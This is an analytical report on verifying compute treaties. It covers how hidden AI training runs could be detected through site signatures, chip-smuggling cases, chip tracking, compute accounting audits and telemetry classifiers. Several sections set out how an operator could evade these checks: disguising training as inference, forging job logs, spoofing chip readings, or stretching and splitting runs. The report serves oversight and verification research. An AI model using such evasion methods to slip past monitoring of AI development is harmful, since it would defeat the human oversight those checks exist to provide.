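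Sound works a little better. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 Hz, depending on the local grid, and the study estimates that a floating sensor could hear them from 5 to 20 km away. That would usually put the sensor inside the country's territorial waters, which extend about 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so investigators would still need sonar images of the seabed to confirm the source. The US Navy's long-range listening network was designed for sound that travels through deep water and is much less useful near the shore.

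Teague and colleagues expect observers to have the best chance of detecting the site before the cluster starts. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay a power cable of this size. Most carry transponders, and radar satellites can spot a ship that switches its transponder off, even through cloud. Few shipyards can build the pressure vessels, and those that can are visible from orbit. Observers would get no warning from these methods if the operator laid the cable before monitoring began or disguised it as commercial work. But repairs would bring ships back to the same spot during the run, so there would probably still be visible activity after construction.

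The study rates hiding a data centre underwater as a harder way to evade a treaty than building it underground or disguising it as an ordinary factory. This suggests that analysts should spend most of their effort on the other two options, which leave less evidence during construction. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use several methods to detect underground digging, though these can't distinguish a data centre from any other tunnel.

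### The signatures compared

The lags in this table run from when a signature appears to the first reasonable suspicion. Confirming the suspicion and responding to it take longer. The 10 MW limit is Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of the size below which satellites become unreliable, and the table applies it to power records as well. The 50 to 100 MW limit is the smallest size that the Federation of American Scientists set out to cover.

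| Signature | What it shows | Likely lag | Basis for the lag | Size below which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and new buildings | Site | 1–2 weeks if analysts already watch the area | Judgement | 50–100 MW |
| | | Over 5 months for anyone who waited for the announcement at Ajman | Measured, one case | |
| Cooling units, generators and substations | Site and its capacity | Days to weeks at a watched site, possibly years elsewhere | Judgement | About 10 MW, with many sites under 100 MW missed |
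| Heat seen by satellite | Activity | About 3–4 weeks with Landsat 8 | Calculated from a known revisit time and an assumed amount of cloud | Unknown |
| Utility announcements | Site and its planned power | 11 weeks after work began at Colossus 1 | Measured, one case | Depends on the utility |
| Meter readings | Activity | Days for a domestic regulator, 1–2 months if a state shares monthly bills, months or more for spies without access | Judgement | About 10 MW, or any size with its own generation |
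| Gas turbines on site | Site and its rough power | Weeks at a watched site | Judgement | Tens of megawatts |
| Rapid swings in power draw | Type of work | Days with a sensor on the supply line | Judgement | Unknown |
| Cable-laying ships and shipyards | Underwater site | Weeks, during construction | Judgement | Unknown |
| Hum from underwater transformers | Activity, but easy to confuse with other sources | Hours, for a sensor within 5–20 km | Judgement, with a calculated range | Unknown, estimated only for 150–200 MW |

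## Tracking AI chips from factory to data centre

Satellites and power records work poorly on small sites, but a hidden cluster of any size needs chips, and someone could monitor the factories that make them. Observers who know where the chips went can look for missing chips instead of hidden buildings. This evidence also appears early, because buying and installing tens of thousands of chips can take up to three times as long as the training run.

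### Why chips may be easier to follow than buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors should concentrate on the chips. They doubt that anyone could reliably find the relevant data centres, because distributed training would let an operator spread a run across many modest sites, and a state that already had the chips could probably hide each site. They think a state could easily afford such a run even if it cost 30% more than a run at a single site.

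They also point out that chips are closer than data centres to what an agreement would regulate. A duty to declare every data centre above, say, 5 MW would cover classified government networks, which few governments would let foreign inspectors enter. Most visits would also be wasted, since over 80% of the electricity data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI. Inspectors who got inside would still have to look for AI chips.

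Tracking AI chips is practical because the supply chain is narrow. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that are necessary for making them. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave, and states would declare the ones they already own. Inspectors could then use cameras and repeat visits, or a security feature on the chip, to check that each chip stayed where its owner declared it. Visits could start as soon as states agreed to them. The security features need more work, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

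Scher and Thiergart would still watch construction, and they think tracking data centres might be enough for domestic rules. But their case for tracking chips depends on a complete count. Observers would miss any chips that a state omitted from its first declaration or that later left the recorded supply chain. US export controls give some idea of how many chips can leave it.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

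The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. Smuggling provides the best available test of chip tracking, because smugglers have to get thousands of controlled chips without the authorities noticing, as the operator of an undeclared run might do.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power. It is also 20 times the 32,500 H100s that could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days, although many buyers hold the chips.

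Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. The first starts with court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted from their legal route. Epoch AI lowered this total to account for claims that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000. The second starts with the black market in China, where reporters had found dozens of sellers. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's yearly sales, then added an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer, which gave 700,000.

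The two results are close, but they support each other less than they seem to. Their intervals are very wide, and the market method follows an earlier estimate by the think tank CNAS (2025) of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the alleged total, and Epoch AI notes that most of the allegations remain unproven.

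The biggest unknown is how much smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on figures for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), with a range of 10% to 80%. Its yearly figures imply that the average smuggled chip had been diverted about a year before Epoch AI published its estimate. If a quarter of the chips had been discovered by then, a rough estimate of M, the mean time to detection, comes from exp(−12 ÷ M) = 0.75, which gives about 42 months.

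| Share of smuggling that came to light within about a year | Mean time to detection | Chance of detection within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 years | 3% |
| 25% | 3.5 years | 7% |
| 80% | 7.5 months | 33% |

If buying the chips, installing them and training the model take a year in total, the chance of detection before training ends is the share in the first column. These figures are no more reliable than the comparison from which Epoch AI borrowed its 25%. A constant rate also fits smuggling badly, since one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. Detection here means that outsiders learned that someone had diverted the chips. They would still have to find the building where the chips are running.

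### How long cases take to surface

In March 2026, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the largest prosecution, against a co-founder of a US server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. Prosecutors allege that the three sold servers with Nvidia chips to a company in South-East Asia, which sent them on to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. The defendants are presumed innocent. Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns people associated with it and says that they deceived it, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

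Prosecutors give a narrow date range for only one batch, at least $510 million of servers that left for China between late April and mid-May 2025. The table counts from late April.

| Event | Date | Lag | In 90-day runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times reports that smugglers have moved over $1 billion of chips since April, without exposing this scheme | July 2025 | About 3 months | 1 |
| Manufacturer audits Company-1's warehouse | August 2025 | 3–4 months | 1.2 |
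| Commerce Department inspection | December 2025 | 7–8 months | 2.5 |
| Prosecutors file the indictment, which a court unseals two days later | 17 March 2026 | Almost 11 months | 3.6 |

Counting from Company-1's first purchase, some time in 2024, the indictment came after 14 to 27 months, or five to nine run-lengths.

Epoch AI estimates that the whole scheme involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the dated batch would be about 29,000. If one buyer had received the whole batch, installed it in three months and started training immediately, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have ended in late November 2025, before the Commerce Department's inspection and almost four months before the indictment. The servers probably went to several buyers, but the dates show that a prosecution this slow would do little to stop a run.

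The manufacturer's compliance staff had doubts much earlier, and they put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Prosecutors allege that the defendants worked to lift the holds, arranged for a friendly auditor and staged thousands of non-working replica servers for inspection. Two checks would have been harder to pass. Company-1 did not have the capacity to store or use all the servers it was buying, according to a passage of the indictment that Epoch AI quotes, so comparing its orders with its electricity supply could have raised the alarm without a visit. An inspector could also have requested electronic identification from the chips, which a replica can't provide.

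Megaspeed took longer to attract attention. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's finding that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's own checks had found about 86,000 at its sites. The 50,000 missing chips, equivalent to roughly 111,000 H100s, could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 26 days. The gap might have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for anything from none to all of the missing chips having reached China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a US senator was still citing Megaspeed as a reason to pass new laws.

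Authorities have sometimes caught shipments before they left. The Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes Operation Gatekeeper, in which federal investigators seized more than $50 million of chips bound for China and other restricted places. A Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty, but Epoch AI concludes from the plea deal that 1,776 H100s reached China. Those chips could perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, five times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

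US authorities have also secretly put location trackers in some AI chip shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can reveal a diversion within days, but only if somebody already suspects the buyer.

Trade statistics cover every buyer, but they arrive late. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Epoch AI published the analysis in September 2026, almost nine months after the end of 2025.

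These lags could be misleading in either direction. They leave out schemes that are still hidden. Smugglers are also easier to find than a state project would be, because dealers have to advertise, while a government equipping its own site needs no customers. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors through online marketplaces.

But export-control investigators have much weaker powers than a treaty might give inspectors. Reselling controlled chips is legal inside China, so US agents can't question the buyers there or search their data centres. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is also short of staff and money. Inspectors with a right to visit any site and see every sales record could be several times faster. They would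 need that speed to catch a 90-day run, because even the manufacturer's own audit in August 2025 began at about the time such a run would have ended if the chips were ready to use when they arrived.

### Registries, location checks and licences

Three proposals would replace investigations with routine reporting. The lags in the table are judgements, and they assume that the system works as designed.

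| Method | Lag | Does it exist on shipped chips? | Installed chips it misses today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry with physical counts | Up to 3 months, if inspectors count every quarter | Chips have serial numbers, but governments share no registry | All |
| Location verification | Days if a working chip stops reporting, up to 3 months if a new one never starts | Nvidia offers software that owners can install | About 99% |
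| Offline licensing | The length of the licence | No | All |

A registry would list every chip by serial number, with its owner and approved location, and record each sale. Inspectors could then check a random sample instead of every chip. If 5% of the chips at a site are missing, a sample of 60 serial numbers has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% are missing, a sample of 300 gives the same chance. The sample has to be random, and inspectors have to test the chips rather than read their labels. Any gap in the first count would also carry over into the registry. If smugglers have moved 660,000 H100-equivalents, a registry started now would begin with at least that many absent or in the wrong place.

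Location verification works by timing messages. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 km away. The nearest part of China is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. An operator can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer unless someone has copied its key to a machine closer to the server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, describes the method as less precise than GPS but much harder to fake. It suggests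 that software alone could add the feature to chips fairly cheaply.

The lag depends on what happens when a chip stops sending messages. Chips fail all the time, so a few dozen stopping each day in a very large cluster would be little cause for suspicion, but five thousand stopping at one address would stand out within a day or two. New chips that smugglers divert on the way to the buyer are harder to detect, because they never send a first message. If honest buyers take three months to install their chips, the system can't treat a missing first message as suspicious until then, and by that time the smugglers' customer could be ready to train. Requiring buyers to switch on and register each server within two weeks of delivery would remove most of this delay.

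The only such system in wide use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a program that customers install on their servers. It works on the H100's generation of chips and later ones, but only the two newest generations can prove their identity cryptographically, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the program at foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, but gave no starting date. The program covers just over 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) implies a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, so even if all the covered chips were recent models, they would make up only about 1% of it.

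*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares several ways to check a chip's location. It finds timed messages, backed by physical inspections, more robust than video inspections or inventory software. It proposes making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and having an independent party run the servers. CSET expects the system mainly to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, and warns that policymakers have given too little attention to the system's shortcomings.

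A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster that a Chinese firm controls through an intermediary. An operator could therefore break an agreement's cap on training using chips that never left their approved building.

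Offline licensing would limit what a diverted chip can do. The chip would work only with a signed licence code that allows a set amount of computation or time, and its owner would have to apply for a new code before the old one ran out. The code could be delivered on a memory stick, so the chip would not need an internet connection. With 30-day licences, a diverted cluster would stop a third of the way through a 90-day run, even if nobody found it. Licences would need to be much shorter to enforce a low threshold, since about 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform 10^24 FLOP in 30 days.

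Nvidia opposes any "kill switch" in its chips, so it is unlikely to build in licensing voluntarily. Older chips would need extra hardware, such as a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case beside the chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test this device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Someone would still have to find those chips first. Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei would also have to take part, since US rules don't cover the chips they make and sell in China.

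### Bills before the US Congress

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, cleared a House committee a week after the Supermicro-linked indictment became public (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on that version, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

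The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

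The bill leaves the Commerce Department a lot of choice. Under the House committee's version from March 2026, periodic audits at the buyer's site would count as a tracking method, and the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits should be random, because a buyer who knows the date can prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the replica servers in the Supermicro-linked case support the point. The bill also would not bring in offline licensing, since it can't be read as requiring a kill switch, according to a passage quoted in *The Chip Security Act*, a CAIS Action Fund page that advocates for the bill.

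If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the one-year deadline intact, chips could leave the United States without tracking until the end of 2027. The requirement applies to exports and transfers of chips, so it would probably not cover chips already abroad until they were legally transferred. Smuggled chips would stay outside the system.

The defence bill is also due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. A separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips in foreign data centres. The department has already used its existing powers to make a rule on this, and the rule took effect in November 2026.

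The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers who report export violations to BIS. The Senate passed it unanimously on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House. The last House step listed in wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) is "Held at the desk", meaning that no committee had taken it up. Unlike the tracking requirement, the bill could help with chips that are already missing, since an insider can report the diversion of hardware of any age.

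## Audits of declared computing power

Chips in a declared data centre can still train a forbidden model, so inspectors need to find out what the chips have been doing. The code that ran there and the resulting weights are among the most valuable secrets a company or government has, so compute accounting is meant to reveal much less than reading all the code would. The operator shows that permitted work took up so much of the chips' time that too little was left for a forbidden run.

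### The account for one month

The example below covers a site with 100,000 H100s over 30 days. The steps follow Baker and colleagues and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but the quantities are invented.

1. Inspectors check the declared number of chips against serial numbers.
2. They work out the capacity. Running nonstop, 100,000 chips supply 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. Electricity meters show that chips were idle for 6 million of those hours, which leaves 66 million to explain.
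3. The operator provides a log of every job, with the code, data, settings and checkpoints that someone would need to repeat it. The log stays encrypted except inside computers that both sides trust.
4. Inspectors pick pieces of the log at random and re-run them on those computers, to confirm that the jobs happened.
5. They add up the operations in the log, say 8.5 × 10^25, and convert the total into chip-hours. At 40% utilisation it explains 60 million, so 6 million remain unexplained.

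At the same utilisation, a 10^26 FLOP run needs 70 million chip-hours. An operator who used the whole remainder for three months would complete only a quarter of such a run, so the site passes if the cap is 10^26 FLOP. It fails if the cap is 10^24 FLOP, because a run of that size needs 0.7 million chip-hours, which the whole site could supply in about seven hours.

The bigger the site, the more precise its accounts have to be. This table shows the share of a site's capacity that a 90-day run would use.

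| H100s at the site | Run of 10^26 FLOP | Run of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 32,500 | 100% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 0.03% |

The conversion in step 5 is the weakest part of the account, because the operator may have used the chips more efficiently than the inspectors assume. If utilisation was 50%, the same log explains only 48 million chip-hours and leaves 18 million unexplained. Over three months that comes to about 55 million, and a 10^26 run at 50% utilisation needs 56 million. A ten-point error in the assumed utilisation can therefore hide almost the entire run.

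Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume the highest utilisation achievable in practice. An honest operator with inefficient software would then seem to have unexplained computing hours, so the researchers propose helping such operators become more efficient, perhaps with compensation. Utilisation varies from under 1% to about 90% depending on the type of work, so inspectors would need a separate estimate for each type.

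Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, but the energy per operation depends on the number format, the clock speed and the temperature. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors would have to decide how much repetition to accept, since an operator could exaggerate the amount to hide other work.

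Auditors could leave some chips out of the calculation. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a site into groups of about 128 chips, with fast links within groups and very slow links between them. Each group could still answer users' text questions, but the groups could not efficiently work together on an ordinary large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables and cameras, but not the code.

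### Re-running a sample

An operator can hide a run by leaving it out of the log, which adds to the remainder, or by describing it as permitted work. Re-running the declared work is meant to catch false descriptions. For a training job, inspectors start from one checkpoint, repeat the calculations up to the next one and compare the results. For a chatbot, they give the declared model a sample of the recorded questions and check that it produces the recorded answers.

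A lower cap makes this check much slower because it requires a larger sample. At the 100,000-chip site, a 10^26 run disguised as other work would make about a third of the log false, so eight random pieces would have a 96% chance of including a false one. For a 10^24 run, the same confidence would require over 900 pieces. If each piece is ten minutes of a job on 10,000 chips and the trusted cluster has 1,000 chips, checking eight pieces would take about 13 hours and checking 900 would take about two months. Shorter pieces would reduce these times.

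The method also assumes that a false log fails when inspectors re-run it. Baker and colleagues list extra tests for forged records, such as requiring the training data to be in a verifiably random order and checking that each checkpoint has memorised the data it most recently saw. Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments, and it is unclear which combination would be enough. Requiring a random order doesn't work for reinforcement learning that generates its data during training.

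Honest work can also fail to match when it is rerun. According to *Sable* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs, the results of ordinary inference vary with the software and with how the computer groups requests, and one different word changes every later word. Baker and colleagues think operators can control this randomness with little overhead for inference. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for a trusted cluster, but earlier systems handled only models of up to 13 billion weights and took up to fifteen minutes per inference. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a less demanding check, in which the provider records the values passing between blocks of the model and the client recomputes selected blocks inside a protected area of a processor.

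### How often inspectors would have to look

Regular inspections limit how long a run can go undetected, if inspectors can examine records of past work as well as what is running that day. The table assumes that runs start on random dates, and its last column allows for the 45 days assumed earlier for confirmation and response.

| Time between inspections | Chance that one falls during a 90-day run | Average wait from the start of the run | Longest wait | Chance that one falls in the first 45 days |
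|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 6 months | 1 year | 12% |
| 6 months | 49% | 3 months | 6 months | 25% |
| 3 months | 99% | 6–7 weeks | 3 months | 49% |
| 1 month | 100%, usually three times | 15 days | 1 month | 100% |

A yearly inspection on a date unknown to the operator would catch one in four 90-day runs while they were under way. An operator who knew the dates could fit the run between two inspections. Unannounced inspections at random times, averaging one a year, would catch 22%, the same as the earlier detection formula gives for a mean time to detection of 12 months.

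Monthly reconciliation works much better, but each report takes time to prepare and may cover only a few days of the run. Suppose reports take two weeks and inspectors investigate when unexplained computing exceeds its normal level by 10% of the site's monthly capacity. A 10^26 run on 32,500 of the 100,000 chips reaches that threshold after nine days within a single month. If it starts with fewer than nine days left in the month, inspectors would not notice it until the next month's report. Depending on when the run starts, it would first come under suspicion between day 23 and day 53, on day 38 on average. About three-quarters of such runs would come under suspicion early enough for inspectors to confirm them and respond before training ended.

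Inspectors also have to add up the unaccounted-for computing over time, because an operator could reach 10^26 FLOP by running 8% of the site for a year without triggering a monthly alarm set at 10%.

### Deadlines already in law

No current law requires this kind of reconciliation. The existing deadlines mostly concern developers who openly report what they are doing.

The EU AI Act's notification rule is the one most closely tied to the training run itself. Under Article 52, as adopted in 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. A developer planning a 10^26 FLOP run knows beforehand that it will pass the threshold, so the notice should be due around the start of training or earlier. Even if the two weeks began only when the model met the threshold, a steady 90-day run would reach 10^25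 FLOP on day 9 and the notice would be due by day 23.

As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 does not require developers to report the start of a training run. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. A developer could finish a run without a critical safety incident and would have to publish a report on the model only when releasing it.

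New York and Illinois have similar reporting rules, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also requires an independent audit every year, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other two states does. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company that first qualified after 2027 could therefore complete a 90-day run before it had to hire an auditor.

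Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audits cover compliance with the act and the developer's internal controls for it. The act is meant to prevent catastrophes, which a version of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. So an auditor might examine risk assessments and procedures without comparing the number of chips with the work they did.

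| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | When it would apply to a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reaching 10^25 FLOP, or knowing that the model will | 2 weeks | Near the start, if the developer obeys |
| California SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Only if there is an incident |
| | Assessing risks from internal use | Every 3 months by default | About once, for a large developer |
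| Illinois SB 315 | Being a large frontier developer, from 2028 | Yearly audit | 25% chance that a yearly check falls during the run |

An operator hiding a run will also miss the EU reporting deadline. The deadline mainly helps once inspectors find the run, because they don't have to argue about whether the operator should have reported it. In Illinois, employees may give earlier warning than auditors, since large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern. Staff can also contact a state hotline.

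### Telling training from other work

Inspectors wouldn't have to wait for the monthly account if the chips continuously showed whether they were training a model. The most thorough public test of this idea is Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026). Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the processor is. The readings don't include the model, its data or its code.

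The experiments covered nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 recordings: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as physics simulations and video processing. They disguised the work in 421 of the training runs. A standard machine-learning classifier labelled each 30-second stretch as training or not, with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy was almost the same with only five seconds of data.

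Training involves an extra calculation, the backward pass, to work out how to change the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as producing the model's output, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much as running the model on it. A developer can spread this extra work out or hide it among other tasks, but cannot remove it and still train in the ordinary way.

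Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they invented disguises and then improved the classifier. Disguises often worked the first time, but the improved classifier recognised all of them once it had seen examples. On types of disguise it had not seen, its accuracy averaged 95% when the evader could not study the classifier, and fell to between 43% and 87% when the evader could. When training used several chips together, as a large run would, the classifier recognised at least 99.6% of it even in unfamiliar disguises. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the monitor has the advantage over the evader.

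That conclusion holds only if the readings are genuine. A cloud company can collect them from its own machines when a customer rents the chips, but a data centre owner who controls the software could report false values. Monitoring an owner would require tamper-resistant hardware that signs the readings. An outside power meter could provide a partial check. When Rahman and Tajdari connected one to a desktop computer, in some disguised runs it picked up extra processor activity that the chip's own readings missed.

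The tests were also much smaller than frontier training runs. They used at most eight chips in one machine and trained models of up to 70 billion weights, all on Nvidia hardware. A run on tens of thousands of chips involves more communication that would have to be hidden, which may make it easier to recognise, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

The classifier's errors matter more when the cap is low. It wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training, so if 100,000 chips were all answering users' questions, it would flag about 3,000 of them at any moment. A 10^26 run on 32,500 of those chips would raise the number flagged to around 34,000. A 10^24 run on 325 chips would raise it by only about 10%, and ordinary changes in the workload could easily do the same. Some sites also train models legally, so inspectors there would have to compare the flags with the log to find undeclared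 training.

### When training looks like inference

Reinforcement learning weakens any test that looks for training, because most of its computation goes to attempting tasks, which is the same kind of work as answering users. Only the smaller part that changes the weights needs a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning in the breakdown of their training runs, so their 98.2% result does not show how well the classifier would recognise it.

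*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post written for people who work on verification, describes how a developer might evade such audits. It might keep about 5% of its computing power on undeclared chips and update the model's weights there, while declared chips produced the attempts the model learns from under the label of inference. The post argues that current prototypes for checking inference would hardly slow this down. It also doubts that outsiders could rule out a hidden share of 5%, because intelligence agencies' past estimates of concealed military equipment had a median error of about 15%.

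The same post sets out three possible answers and thinks that any one of them would probably be enough against today's algorithms:

- Inspectors could account for more than 95% of the declared chips' computation or memory. The developer would then gain little from the rest that the hidden chips couldn't already provide.
- They could re-run samples of the answers precisely enough to leave less than 0.01% of the traffic unexplained. The attempts come from a changing, undeclared model, so they would not match the declared one. Current prototypes leave about 1% unexplained.
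- They could make the operator erase the chips' memory every few minutes and reload only approved models.

The 95% target looks hard to reach with the accounts described above. In the worked example, changing the assumed utilisation from 40% to 50% moved 12 million of 66 million chip-hours (18%) in or out of the remainder. Measuring memory instead of computation avoids that problem, since inspectors can ask a chip to return data it could not have recreated in time. The post estimates that developers would need at least a year to work around any of the three measures, unless AI systems were doing much of the research. In a later note, its writer was more optimistic, expecting prototypes of some of the measures within months.

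The objection is weaker when an operator wants a new model from scratch, because pre-training it requires many backward passes. The danger is greater when the operator already has a strong pre-trained model, because reinforcement learning may be all that remains. An agreement could count the computation spent on attempts during reinforcement learning towards the cap, as some proposals already do for a model's earlier training. That rule would be easy to write, but inspectors would still need one of the technical checks to enforce it.

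### What exists and what still needs work

The most practical tool today is a cloud company's own records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors use allocation logs and bills to calculate how many FLOP each customer has used. Providers would have to share the results, since a customer could divide its work among several providers. The records are much less useful when the provider or its government is hiding the run.

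*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes future secure hardware that would issue a receipt for each job without revealing its contents. Operators could add up the receipts to show that none of the work belonged to a run above the cap. Inspectors would no longer need to rely on operators' own logs.

The table gives published estimates of development time. Those by Scher and Thiergart date from November 2024 but count from the start of serious effort, so work with the shorter estimates is not necessarily finished.

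| Tool | What exists | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage and billing audits | Records, but no shared system | No estimate in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* |
| Registry of chip use | Company logs | Under 1 year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Ordinary network equipment | Under 1 year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Compute accounting | Partial methods | Under 1 year (Scher and Thiergart) |
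| Re-running parts of training jobs | Limited experiments | 1–5 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Re-running samples of model answers | Prototypes | Probably about 1 year (*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*) |
| Telemetry classifier | Working software for small tests | No estimate for the secure hardware it needs |
| Secure hardware that monitors chips | Designs | 2–5 years (Scher and Thiergart) |

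The estimate for compute accounting seems optimistic, because the accounts are only as reliable as the method used to check the logs, and a method that re-runs training jobs may take up to five years to develop. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems still included accurate models of how efficiently each job should run, suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted clusters.

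Scher and Thiergart point out that giving inspectors direct access to the code can replace many of the unfinished tools, so an agreement could start before those tools were ready. Each government would then have to let foreign inspectors see the programs and models it most wants to protect. To prevent leaks, it might keep the inspectors on site and limit their contact with home.

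## Running slower or in many places to stay below thresholds

An operator who cannot hide a large cluster can use a smaller one for longer or spread the work over many small sites. Either choice leaves less to see in any one place, but a longer run gives observers more time to look, and spreading the work gives them more sites to find.

### Stretching a run over more time

A slower run helps an operator avoid detection only if small sites are disproportionately hard to find. To put numbers on this, suppose the detection rate is proportional to the number of chips raised to some power a. The operator's total exposure is the rate multiplied by the duration T, and for a run of fixed size the number of chips varies as 1/T, so

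exposure ∝ T × (1/T)^a = T^(1 − a)

Stretching the run lowers the chance of detection if a is above 1 and raises it if a is below 1. The table starts from the earlier example of a 90-day run and a mean time to detection of 12 months.

| a | Exposure if the duration doubles | Chance of discovery, 90 days | 180 days | 360 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up 100% | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.5 | Up 41% | 22% | 30% | 39% |
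| 1 | No change | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | Down 50% | 22% | 12% | 6% |

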